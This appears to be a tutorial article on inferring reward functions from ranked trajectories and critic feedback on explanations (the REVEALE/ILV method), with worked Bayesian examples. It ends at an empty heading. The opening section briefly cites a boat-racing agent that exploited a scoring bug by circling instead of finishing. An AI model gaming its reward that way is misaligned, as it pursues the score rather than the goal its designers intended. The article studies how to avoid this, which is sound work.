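# Updating beliefs about reward functions from explanations and critic feedback

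## Why does behaviour not settle which reward was intended?

A reward function is a rule that gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of these numbers. Chess has an obvious reward function (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs that learned from it play better than any human. Most tasks have no obvious reward function, and attempts to write one can end up rewarding unintended behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles.

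Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would account for what people do, or for how they rank recorded behaviour. Economists work on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

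Observed behaviour usually fits many reward functions equally well. One of them may be the intended reward, meaning the one the human wants the system to pursue, but the others can match it on every recorded case and differ on the next. A recent line of work tries to narrow the candidates with explanations. The system states what makes the reward high or low under its current best guess, a critic (a person or a program) judges that statement, and the system treats the judgement as evidence alongside the behaviour. How much this can add depends on which reward functions the behaviour fails to rule out.

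### From rankings to a posterior

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a self-driving car, a state might record what is on the road ahead and how fast the car is moving, and the actions might be braking and driving on. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states the system passes through when it follows a policy.

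Much of the theory uses a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state (such as whether there is a pedestrian, or whether there is a dog) and w contains a weight for each feature. Learning the reward then means learning w.

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possible reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

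The prior P(R) is the probability, before any evidence, that R is the intended reward function. The likelihood P(D|R) is the probability of the data D if R were the intended reward. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one over all reward functions gives the posterior P(R|D). Any reward function with positive posterior probability is a candidate, and the most probable candidate is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward.

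Early Bayesian methods computed the likelihood from demonstrations, which meant solving the whole decision problem afresh for every reward function they tried. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided that cost by using ranked trajectories, pairs of recorded behaviours in which one is marked as better. Their likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

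$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau^1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau^1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau^2)}}$$

R(τ) is the sum of the rewards of the states in τ, and τ¹ ≻ τ² means that τ¹ ranks higher. β ≥ 0 is the confidence placed in the rankings. At β = 0, either trajectory is equally likely to rank higher, so the data carry no information. If one trajectory's total reward is one unit higher, its chance of ranking first is 73 percent at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 5. As β approaches infinity, a single contradicted ranking is enough to rule out a reward function. Computing these probabilities requires only sums over recorded states, and Brown and colleagues could draw 100,000 samples from the posterior for an Atari game in five minutes on a laptop.

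### Four rewards and one set of recordings

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, illustrate the problem with a car approaching a pedestrian who is walking two dogs. In the recordings the driver always stops for such a group. Dogs usually come with people, so the data contain no dog on its own. Suppose further that no pedestrian crosses alone and nothing else lies on the road. Four reward functions then fit, each with the same penalty for failing to stop in the recorded scene:

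| Reward function | Pedestrian with dogs (recorded) | Dog alone | Pedestrian alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁: stop for pedestrians | stop | drive on | stop | drive on |
| R₂: stop for pedestrians with dogs | stop | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| R₃: stop for either | stop | stop | stop | drive on |
| R₄: stop for any object | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The intended reward is R₃. Set the penalty at −1 and take one ranked pair, a drive in which the car stops above a drive in which it does not. All four functions give the first drive 0 and the second −1, so at β = 1 all four assign the ranking a probability of 0.73. After a thousand such pairs the likelihood is 0.73 to the thousandth power, a minute number, and it is the same minute number four times over. In the comparison between any two candidates it cancels:

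$$\frac{P(R_3 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_3)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_3)}{P(R_2)} = 1 \times \frac{P(R_3)}{P(R_2)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the learner began with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it ends with the same probabilities, and the MAP reward is R₁, under which the car does not stop for a stray dog. With a uniform prior, the choice among the four is arbitrary. Mahmud and colleagues call this reward ambiguity and measure it by the size of the set of reward functions that fit the evidence (a count if the set is finite, a volume if it is continuous). Here the size is four, and the thousand pairs do not reduce it.

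Suppose a reward function is linear, with one feature marking a pedestrian and another marking a dog, and the two features always take the same value in the recordings. Then only the sum of their weights affects the likelihood. Weights of −1 for the pedestrian and 0 for the dog fit as well as −½ and −½, and so do −5 and +4, which would reward the car for driving at a lone dog. The same problem occurs in WaterWorld, one of the small test environments that Mahmud and colleagues use. During training the water always lies on the same grid squares, so a penalty for water cannot be distinguished from a penalty for those squares. In LavaLand, another of these environments, no training state contains lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and any value fits equally well.

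More data can resolve this kind of ambiguity if they include situations in which the candidate rewards differ. One ranked pair with a lone dog in it would favour R₃ and R₄ over R₁ and R₂. More recordings from the same streets probably will not contain one, and Mahmud and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising as they added trajectories from a fixed source. Releasing dogs into traffic to collect the missing footage would be dangerous, and a designer cannot list in advance every situation that the recordings lack.

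### Differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Reward functions can assign different numbers everywhere and still make the same actions optimal. The simplest case is multiplying every reward by a positive constant. In the Bradley-Terry formula, R appears only in the product βR, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel decisions, makes the same point about rescaling and noise in general. It also warns that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when episode length is controlled. When two drives are compared, the added amounts cancel if the drives are equally long, but otherwise the longer drive gains or loses because of its length alone.

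Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, its "potential", to each state, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The extra terms add reward when the system enters a state and subtract the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. If γ = 0.5 and the potential is 0 at A and 4 at B, going from A to B adds 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2. Going back subtracts 4, which the discount halves to 2, so the round trip adds nothing. Over an endless trajectory everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change, so R and R′ have the same optimal policies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the converse for experts whose choices include a standard form of random noise: if the transitions and the discount factor are known, their behaviour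 determines the reward function up to a potential of this kind and no further.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether this ambiguity matters. Two reward functions are indistinguishable to a data source if they would produce identical data, and the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all such reward functions lead to the same result for that purpose. Differences in shaping and scale are harmless when the purpose is to compute an optimal policy. The four driving rewards, however, no longer all lead to the same result once the car meets a dog alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that several reward functions can remain possible even with infinite data, and that identifying a single one is often unnecessary.

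Rankings carry more information about the reward than demonstrations, and noisy rankings carry more than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare arbitrary fragments of trajectories, with errors that exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model and a known β, infinitely many comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If a rater picks the better fragment 73 percent of the time, that rate shows how much better it is, whereas an infallible rater's choices show only the order. Comparisons of whole trajectories from the starting states still leave some shaping undetermined. These results assume infinite data and a perfectly correct model of human error, so they describe the best case and guarantee little for a few hundred rankings.

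Shaping is also not always harmless. In the form given above, it preserves optimal policies under any transition function. Rawat and Rust instead average the next state's potential over the current transitions, as is done when the reward depends only on state and action. If the transitions then change, the reward still contains the old averages, and two reward functions that used to produce the same behaviour can produce different behaviour. This could happen when a car that learned its reward on dry roads drives on ice. Varied data help, and Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions identifies the reward up to a constant. Mahmud and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state, which excludes most shaped versions.

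### What a person wants and how well the person plans

So far we have assumed that the human is reliable or makes mistakes that follow a known pattern. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian with dogs but drives past a dog on its own. The driver may not care about dogs, or may care a great deal and not have been looking.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by splitting a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner could be one that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy. They also show that someone who acts on a reward inferred from the policy alone cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

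A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such planners, contrived as they are, and most of the paper explains why. A planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero, takes hardly any more description than the policy itself. The same is true of a planner that greedily takes the immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do. And if a sensible planner and reward account for the behaviour, then a planner that gets everything backwards, paired with the negative of that reward, accounts for it equally well and is about as simple. On that reading, a driver who brakes for pedestrians wants to hit them but always chooses the actions that least serve that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, which they support with qualitative arguments about how many biases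 humans have and how arbitrary those biases are.

The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the person's whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, and watching the person in further environments need not remove it. An assumption about how people plan can help. They call this a normative assumption because no amount of behaviour could establish it. The Bradley-Terry model already contains one. Reversing the signs of both β and R leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so only the requirement that β be at least zero stops the learner from concluding that raters rank what they dislike above what they like. This requirement is very reasonable, but it comes from the modeller and could not have been learned from the rankings.

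### Judging the reasons as well as the behaviour

Explanations are meant to resolve the ambiguity that missing footage leaves in the driving example. Mahmud and colleagues propose that the system explain its MAP reward at a recorded state, that a critic judge the explanation, and that the system use the judgement to update its posterior. The explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each feature's influence on the reward. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives sample scores for a system that has settled on R₂ and is evaluating a scene with a dog accompanied by people: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the combination and 0.1 for objects in general. A critic who wants the car to stop for either can see that half the total depends on the two appearing together and very little on the dogs.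 This warns the critic that the car may not stop for a lone dog, even though the scene doesn't contain one. The critic has to know what should make a state good or bad, but doesn't need to have thought of the lone dog beforehand.

A critic's verdict is also human behaviour, so interpreting it requires an assumption about how well critics judge, just as interpreting a ranking requires an assumption about β. But although each recorded ranking is equally probable under R₂ and R₃, the two candidates give different explanations of the same recorded scene. A critic's preference for one explanation is then more likely under one candidate than the other, so the posterior odds between R₂ and R₃ can move away from the prior odds.

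## How does a critic's verdict on an explanation change the posterior?

Mahmud and colleagues call their framework REVEALE (reward verification and re-alignment using explanations) and the algorithm that carries it out ILV (iterative learning and verification of reward). ILV needs the ranked trajectories D and a list of test states from the same recordings, which the critic can choose or a program can draw at random. It then goes through these steps:

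1. Compute the posterior from D and find the MAP reward.
2. At each test state s, run a verification test: "explain the reward at state s". The system shows the critic the MAP reward's value at s and a feature attribution for it.
3. If the critic approves the explanation, store it as correct.
4. If the critic rejects it, ask for the correct explanation. If the critic cannot supply one, draw a different reward function from the posterior, explain that one at the same state, and ask which of the two explanations is better.
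5. Add the answers to C, the set of all verdicts so far. Compute a new posterior from D and C together and find the new MAP reward.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the MAP reward passes every test.

In the driving example, the MAP reward is R₂ (stop for pedestrians with dogs). According to the 2024 restatement by Mahmud and colleagues, the system reports a reward of −0.1 along with the feature scores. The critic can object to the low score for dogs, but not to the −0.1. After the critic rejects the explanation, the system draws R₃ (stop for either) from the posterior and explains it. The critic prefers this explanation, which raises the probability of R₃ relative to R₂. If the critic cannot tell the two explanations apart, the system can draw more reward functions from the posterior.

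For a linear reward, Brown and colleagues compute the first posterior by a random walk over weights. The program adds up each trajectory's features once, so its total reward under any weights w is a short weighted sum. The walk starts from random weights. At each step, the program nudges the weights slightly, rescales them to length 1 and computes the ratio of the new weights' posterior probability to the old weights'. It moves to the new weights if the ratio exceeds a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise keeps the old ones. Because it uses only this ratio, it never has to compute the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The walk always accepts more probable weights and sometimes accepts less probable ones, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and colleagues took 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and thinned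 the rest because neighbouring steps are nearly alike.

ILV tests only the MAP reward, which can be a poor summary of the posterior. When Brown and colleagues trained policies for Enduro, a racing game, the MAP reward led to an average score of 135 and the posterior mean to 488. In Breakout, the two did about equally well. *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper with pseudo-code for ILV, notes that changing one line makes the algorithm use the mean reward instead. The pseudo-code also records the best reward function tested so far, scored by how probable it makes D and by how closely its explanations match those the critic supplied or preferred.

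### Why the verdict is the evidence

The system computes an explanation of candidate R₂ from R₂ itself, so the explanation contains no information about what the human wants. Even if the system printed explanations of every candidate, the posterior should not change. The system gets new information only when the critic responds.

The quantity that measures this information is P(C|R), the probability that the critic would give these verdicts if R were the intended reward. It enters Bayes' rule as one more factor:

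$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\,P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The R in this formula need not be the reward function that the system explained. Suppose the system explains R₂ and the critic rejects the explanation. To update R₃, we use the probability that a critic who wants R₃ would reject an explanation of R₂, which is high. To update R₂, we use the probability that a critic who wants R₂ would reject a correct explanation of it, which is low because the critic would have to make a mistake. The rejection therefore counts against R₂ and in favour of R₃, although the critic has not yet seen an explanation of R₃. A single verdict can update every candidate, as long as the system can work out what a critic who wanted that candidate would have answered.

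Strictly, the factor should be P(C|D,R). Mahmud and colleagues drop the D because they assume that explanations depend only on the reward function, which needs to be examined separately. If that assumption holds, P(C|R) can distinguish between the four driving rewards, which P(D|R) could not.

### Three ways to score the features

How much P(C|R) differs between candidates depends on what the critic sees. Mahmud and colleagues use three kinds of feature attribution, all borrowed from work on explaining classifiers and other learned models.

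The **gradient** is the rate at which the reward changes as each feature changes, ∂R(s)/∂φ(s). For a linear reward R(s) = w·φ(s), the gradient is w at every state. A test on any training state therefore shows the critic all the weights, including those for features absent from that state. In LavaLand, no training state contains lava, but the gradient at an ordinary patch of ground still includes the candidate's weight for lava, so a critic who sees only training states can spot a mistake in that weight.

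A **saliency map** is the absolute value of the gradient, |∂R(s)/∂φ(s)|. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced it to show which pixels of a picture matter most to an image classifier. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but near any given picture a weighted sum approximates it, with the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel as the weights. The sign of a derivative hardly matters for locating objects, which was Simonyan and colleagues' aim, but it matters a great deal for a reward function. Without the sign, a candidate that penalises hitting dogs has the same saliency map as one that rewards it by the same amount.

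**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no derivatives and works on any model that returns a number. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input x as a list of components that are present or absent, such as the words in a document. They make many altered copies of the input by leaving out components at random, run the model on each copy, and fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original:

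$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the model to explain, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ lists the components that z still has. The proximity π_x(z) shrinks as z gets less like x. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of components in the explanation. The weights of the best-fitting g are the explanation. When LIME explains a reward, f is the candidate reward and the copies are states near s. If the candidate is linear and the explanation is allowed to include every feature, the best fit is the candidate itself, so LIME and the gradient give the same scores. For other candidates, LIME averages over a neighbourhood of s, and if the reward is strongly non-linear within that neighbourhood, there may be no linear explanation that describes it faithfully.

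Ribeiro and colleagues also show what a reader can learn from such scores. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those are in the atheism class. Like the dogs that always come with a pedestrian, the word nearly always came with one class, so more posts from the same collection would not have exposed the error. Anyone who knows what atheism is can see from the explanation that something is wrong. The same person may not be able to say what the scores should have been, which is why Mahmud and colleagues regard ranking as the more realistic kind of feedback.

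### From verdicts to constraints

To turn a verdict into a probability, ILV measures the distance d between two explanations, where X_R(s) denotes the explanation of reward R at state s. The distance might be Euclidean (the straight-line distance between two lists of scores) or based on cosine similarity, which compares only their directions. Mahmud and colleagues use cosine similarity for linear rewards, so scores of (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5) count as the same explanation. This is reasonable because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal.

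An oracle explanation X_O(s) is the exact explanation that the intended reward would produce. If the critic supplies one, the intended reward must reproduce it:

$$d\bigl(X_O(s),\,X_R(s)\bigr) = 0$$

If the critic instead prefers the explanation of reward A to the explanation of reward B, the intended reward's own explanation must be closer to A's:

$$d\bigl(X_A(s),\,X_R(s)\bigr) < d\bigl(X_B(s),\,X_R(s)\bigr)$$

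This assumes that critics choose whichever explanation is closer to the one they have in mind, and that they measure closeness the way the system does. A critic who thinks a wrong sign is far worse than a wrong size would rank some pairs differently, and ILV would update incorrectly on those rankings. Mahmud and colleagues assume in their analysis that critics share the system's measure and rank explanations correctly.

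The hard likelihood gives every reward function that meets all the constraints the same value and gives the rest zero:

$$P(C \mid R) = \begin{cases} 1/Z & \text{if } R \text{ meets every constraint in } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Z is a constant, so it cancels. A candidate reward function that violates any constraint is permanently ruled out, while the relative odds of the remaining candidates are still those set by the ranked trajectories. If β also approaches infinity, only reward functions that fit both the behaviour and the verdicts remain.

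ILV treats approvals and rejections unequally. It stores an approved explanation as an oracle explanation, as if the critic had written exactly those values. A rejection produces no constraint by itself; only the correction or ranking that follows it does. One could easily add a rule that a rejection eliminates every reward with exactly that explanation, but this would remove much less than a ranking, which eliminates every reward nearer to the losing explanation than to the winning one.

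### Four candidates and three verdicts

Let a state have two features, one for a pedestrian and one for a dog, and let R(s) be the reward for failing to stop. In the recordings the two always appear together. Take four linear candidates, each with prior probability ¼:

- w₁ = (−1, 0) penalises only the pedestrian.
- w₂ = (−0.75, −0.25) penalises mostly the pedestrian.
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.5) penalises both equally, and is the intended reward.
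- w₄ = (0, −1) penalises only the dog.

R₂ from the earlier table does not appear because it depends on the combination, which a linear reward would need another feature to represent. The DogWalk test environment of Mahmud and colleagues includes such a feature. Every candidate gives the recorded scene a total of −1, so D leaves each at probability ¼. The explanations are gradients, which for a linear reward are the weights, and the distance is Euclidean.

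With a four-way tie, ILV has to pick a MAP reward arbitrarily. If it picks w₁ and explains it, the critic rejects the explanation because they would have scored both features −0.5. ILV then draws w₂ as the alternative. The critic's scores are 0.71 away from w₁ and 0.35 away from w₂, so the critic prefers w₂. Neither explanation is right, and the critic can state this preference without claiming otherwise.

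ILV does not know the critic's scores. It has to ask of each candidate which explanation the critic would have preferred if that candidate were the intended reward:

| If the intended reward were | Distance to w₂'s explanation | Distance to w₁'s explanation | The critic would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.35 | 0 | w₁ |
| w₂ | 0 | 0.35 | w₂ |
| w₃ | 0.35 | 0.71 | w₂ |
| w₄ | 1.06 | 1.41 | w₂ |

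Only w₁ contradicts the verdict, so its probability drops to zero and those of the other three rise to ⅓ each. The weights w₄ remain possible even though they are exactly as far from the intended reward as w₁. This is because the verdict implies that the dog should count for more than it does under w₁, and it does count for more under w₄.

Suppose ILV explains w₄ next, and after the rejection offers w₂ again. The critic prefers w₂, at a distance of 0.35 against 0.71. A critic who wanted w₄ would have chosen w₄, so that candidate goes, and w₂ and w₃ are left with ½ each. ILV then explains w₂ and offers w₃ as the alternative. The critic prefers w₃, which matches exactly, and w₂ drops out:

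| After | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked trajectories only | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| w₂ preferred to w₁ | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| w₂ preferred to w₄ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| w₃ preferred to w₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the next round, ILV explains w₃, the critic approves, and the algorithm stops. Cosine similarity would have eliminated the same candidates in the same order.

The learner ends up certain partly because it considered so few candidates. Suppose it had instead considered every way of dividing the −1 between the two features. Each ranking would then rule out the weights on one side of the midpoint between the two explanations. Preferring w₂ to w₁ rules out dog weights between 0 and −0.125. Preferring w₂ to w₄ rules out everything beyond −0.625, and preferring w₃ to w₂ rules out everything up to −0.375. The learner would know only that the dog weight lies between −0.375 and −0.625.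 With either set of candidates, a correction from the critic giving the scores (−0.5, −0.5) would have identified the exact weights immediately.

Approval is riskier. If ILV had explained w₂ first and the critic had approved the explanation because three quarters and one quarter seemed roughly right, ILV would have stored (−0.75, −0.25) as an oracle explanation. The intended reward does not produce that explanation, so the posterior probability of the intended reward would have been zero from then on.

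The example also leaves out Brown and colleagues' rescaling of weights to length 1. Rescaling would change w₃ to about (−0.71, −0.71), which gives the recorded scene a total of −1.41, while w₁ would still give it −1. At a fixed β, the rankings would then slightly favour w₃ before any critic feedback. This preference would come from the choice of scale, since the recordings still contain no dog on its own.

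### Critics who make mistakes

The hard likelihood suits a critic who never errs. Now suppose that the critic gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. If w₁ were the intended reward, preferring w₂ to w₁ would be a mistake, with probability 0.1. Under any other candidate it would be the right answer, with probability 0.9. For w₁, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w_1 \mid D, C) = \frac{0.1 \times \tfrac14}{0.1 \times \tfrac14 + 3 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac14} = \frac{0.1}{2.8} \approx 0.036$$

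and each of the other three rises to 0.9/2.8, or about 0.321. This is a soft likelihood, since the verdict lowers the probability of w₁ without removing it. If the critic's errors are independent of one another, the same three verdicts as before leave w₃ at 0.81, w₂ and w₄ at 0.09 each, and w₁ at 0.01.

The two likelihoods differ most when the critic makes a mistake. Suppose the critic wrongly prefers w₁ to w₂ in the first verdict and gets the other two right. Under the hard likelihood, the mistake eliminates w₂, w₃ and w₄. The last verdict, that w₃ is better than w₂, then eliminates w₁, because a critic who wanted w₁ would have preferred w₂. No candidate is left, and the formula divides zero by zero. Under the soft likelihood, the mistake raises the probability of w₁ to 0.75, and the two correct verdicts bring w₁ and w₃ level at 0.45. If the critic were asked again about w₁ and w₂ and answered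 correctly, w₃ would rise to 0.75. This recovery depends on the mistake being a one-off slip. A critic who misunderstands what the scores mean will give the same wrong answer every time, and if the soft likelihood treats those answers as independent, each one will shift more probability to the candidates that fit the wrong answer.

A fixed error rate is crude in another way. People seldom confuse a very good explanation with a very bad one, and often hesitate between two that are equally far off. The soft likelihood that Mahmud and colleagues use takes this into account. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with distances between explanations in place of the rewards of trajectories:

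$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid R) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d_A}}{e^{-\alpha d_A} + e^{-\alpha d_B}}$$

d_A and d_B are the distances from R's own explanation to the explanations of A and B. The parameter α ≥ 0 is the confidence placed in the critic and works as β does for trajectories. As α approaches infinity, the formula turns into the hard constraint. Setting α to about 6.2 reproduces the 90 percent critic exactly in the comparison of w₁ with w₂, because the two distances differ by 0.35 whichever candidate is the intended one. The comparison of w₂ with w₄ is another matter. If w₄ were intended, its own explanation would be a perfect match and w₂'s would be 1.06 away, so the chance of the critic preferring w₂ would be about 1 in 730. After all three verdicts w₄ has a probability of about 0.001, where the fixed error rate left it at 0.09, and w₃ has risen to 0.88.

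An oracle explanation can also be softened, for example by multiplying each candidate's probability by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between its explanation and the critic's, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much the correction counts. If the critic supplies (−0.5, −0.5) at the outset, the probability of w₃ rises from 0.25 to 0.37 at λ = 1 and to 0.97 at λ = 10. The designer has to choose λ, because the ranked trajectories contain no information about how well people judge explanations. In the workshop paper, Mahmud and colleagues describe these factors as a prior over reward functions and not as a likelihood, but the posterior is the same product either way.

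### Rewards that a neural network represents

For a non-linear reward, Mahmud and colleagues use a neural network R_θ with adjustable parameters θ. A random walk over so many parameters takes a very long time to give a good estimate, so the usual alternative is to repeatedly adjust θ in whichever direction improves the fit. This doesn't work with the hard likelihood, which is zero almost everywhere and stays at zero after a small adjustment to a bad network. The soft likelihoods increase gradually as the fit improves, so they can guide the adjustments.

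The program minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits, with one part for the behaviour and one for the verdicts:

$$L(\theta) = L_D(\theta) + \lambda\,L_E(\theta)$$

L_D is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the ranked trajectories. Mahmud and colleagues take it from T-REX, a method described in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX cuts the ranked recordings into many partial trajectories and compares those, so that a small number of recordings is enough to train a network. L_E depends on the type of verdict. For oracle explanations it is the sum of the distances between the critic's explanations and the network's. For rankings it is the negative logarithm of the soft likelihood:

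$$L_E(\theta) = -\sum_{(A \succ B)\,\in\, C} \log \frac{e^{-\alpha d_A}}{e^{-\alpha d_A} + e^{-\alpha d_B}}$$

with d_A and d_B now measured from the network's current explanation. Each time θ changes, the explanation at every test state changes as well, and the program has to recompute it. In the ranking case, minimising the total is the same as maximising P(D|R_θ) × P(C|R_θ)^λ. At λ = 0 the verdicts drop out and the method reduces to T-REX.

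L_D depends only on the total reward that the network gives to each recorded trajectory. Many networks agree on those totals but differ in their gradients, which describe how the reward would change if the dog were there without its owner. L_E scores the gradients, so it can favour one of these networks over another when L_D cannot. A linear reward has the same gradient everywhere, so a verdict at one state applies to every state. A network's gradient can vary from state to state, so a verdict on a busy crossing may do little to correct the reward on an empty road.

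Minimising this loss also produces a single reward function, not a posterior. The system then has no measure of how many other candidates fit equally well, and no ready supply of alternatives to show a critic who has just rejected an explanation. The workshop paper suggests altering the explanations the system already has, or running a version of the random walk that uses derivatives to choose its steps, which its authors expect to work well for large networks.

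## When does an explanation depend only on the reward?

REVEALE replaces P(C|D,R) with P(C|R), and the one justification given is that explanations depend only on the reward function. Mahmud and colleagues repeat that clause word for word in their 2024 restatement.

The clause combines a claim about the program with a claim about the critic. Given the same state and candidate reward, the program must produce the same explanation, whatever recordings it learned from. The critic's verdict C must depend on the recordings D only through the intended reward R, so that someone who knew R could not predict C any better by studying D. Statisticians call this conditional independence of C and D given R. The first condition can hold when the second fails. For example, a gradient is a fixed function of the reward, but a critic who has just watched the recordings may approve it because it matches what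 the car did in them.

D and C can be related even if they are conditionally independent given the reward. If people rank drives higher when the car stops for dogs, we should expect the critic to like explanations with a large score for dogs, because the same wishes influence both the rankings and the critic's feedback. The assumption only excludes connections that don't come from those shared wishes.

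### Questions that come from the posterior

The explanation also always depends on the recordings D, which supply the test states and help determine which reward function the learner explains. With different recordings, the critic would have seen a different explanation and might have given a different verdict.

So if C contains only the words "approved" and "rejected", P(C|D,R) and P(C|R) differ even in the best case. In the worked example with four candidate weights, suppose the critic wants w₃, which weights both features equally, and answers correctly 90 percent of the time. The critic will reject the explanation with probability 0.9 if D led the learner to explain w₁, but with probability 0.1 if D led it to explain w₃. The probability of rejection therefore depends on D, even though the intended reward is the same in both cases.

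The solution is to store the question with the answer. Let q be everything the learner shows the critic (the state and one or two explanations) and let a be the answer. Then

$$P(q, a \mid D, R) = P(q \mid D, R)\;P(a \mid q, D, R)$$

The learner picks q using D and perhaps some random numbers. It has no access to the intended reward, so P(q|D,R) is the same number for every candidate and cancels. If the critic knows nothing else about D, the second factor is P(a|q,R), which leaves

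$$P(R \mid D, q, a) \propto P(a \mid q, R)\;P(D \mid R)\;P(R)$$

The same argument holds over many rounds. The question in round five depends on D and the first four questions and answers, but the learner has recorded all of these, so the probability of asking that question is again the same for every candidate. Stopping once the MAP reward passes every test is harmless for the same reason.

There is therefore no limit on how selectively a learner can choose its questions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suggest picking the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain under the current belief. In their grid worlds, it worked best to ask for demonstrations at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. ILV can use such a rule too, because each of its constraints includes the state and the explanations that the critic judged; a tally of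 rejections would not be enough.

### Questions that the critic chooses

Mahmud and colleagues also let the critic pick the test states, reasoning that a knowledgeable person can spot the ones that matter. The critic has access to the intended reward, so the choice of state can itself be evidence about that reward. Suppose a critic who wants the car to stop for dogs would pick a scene with dogs 60 percent of the time, and a critic who does not care about dogs would pick one 20 percent of the time. Choosing a dog scene then triples the odds that the critic wants the car to stop for dogs, before the learner has explained anything. An update that ignores this choice usually only loses information, because the factor for the answer is still correct.

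Jeon and colleagues tested how much such choices can add. They call the choice of feedback type a "meta-choice". In their experiment, a robot crosses a grid that contains lava, and a simulated person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction leads through lava, so a sensible person switches the robot off. A learner that took the unused option into account became more confident that lava is bad than a learner that interpreted only the switching-off. It also had lower regret in new environments, meaning that it lost less reward by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one.

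The gain depends on people choosing deliberately. When the simulated person picked between the two kinds of feedback at random but the learner assumed a deliberate choice, the posterior was badly wrong and regret was high. When the person chose with at least moderate care, it made little difference if the learner misjudged how much. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption of deliberate choice if people turn out to choose poorly.

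ILV similarly lets its critic either correct a rejected explanation or rank it against another. A critic may choose to rank because they don't know the right scores, or to save effort. These reasons have different implications for the reward, but ILV treats them alike.

### Explanations of actions

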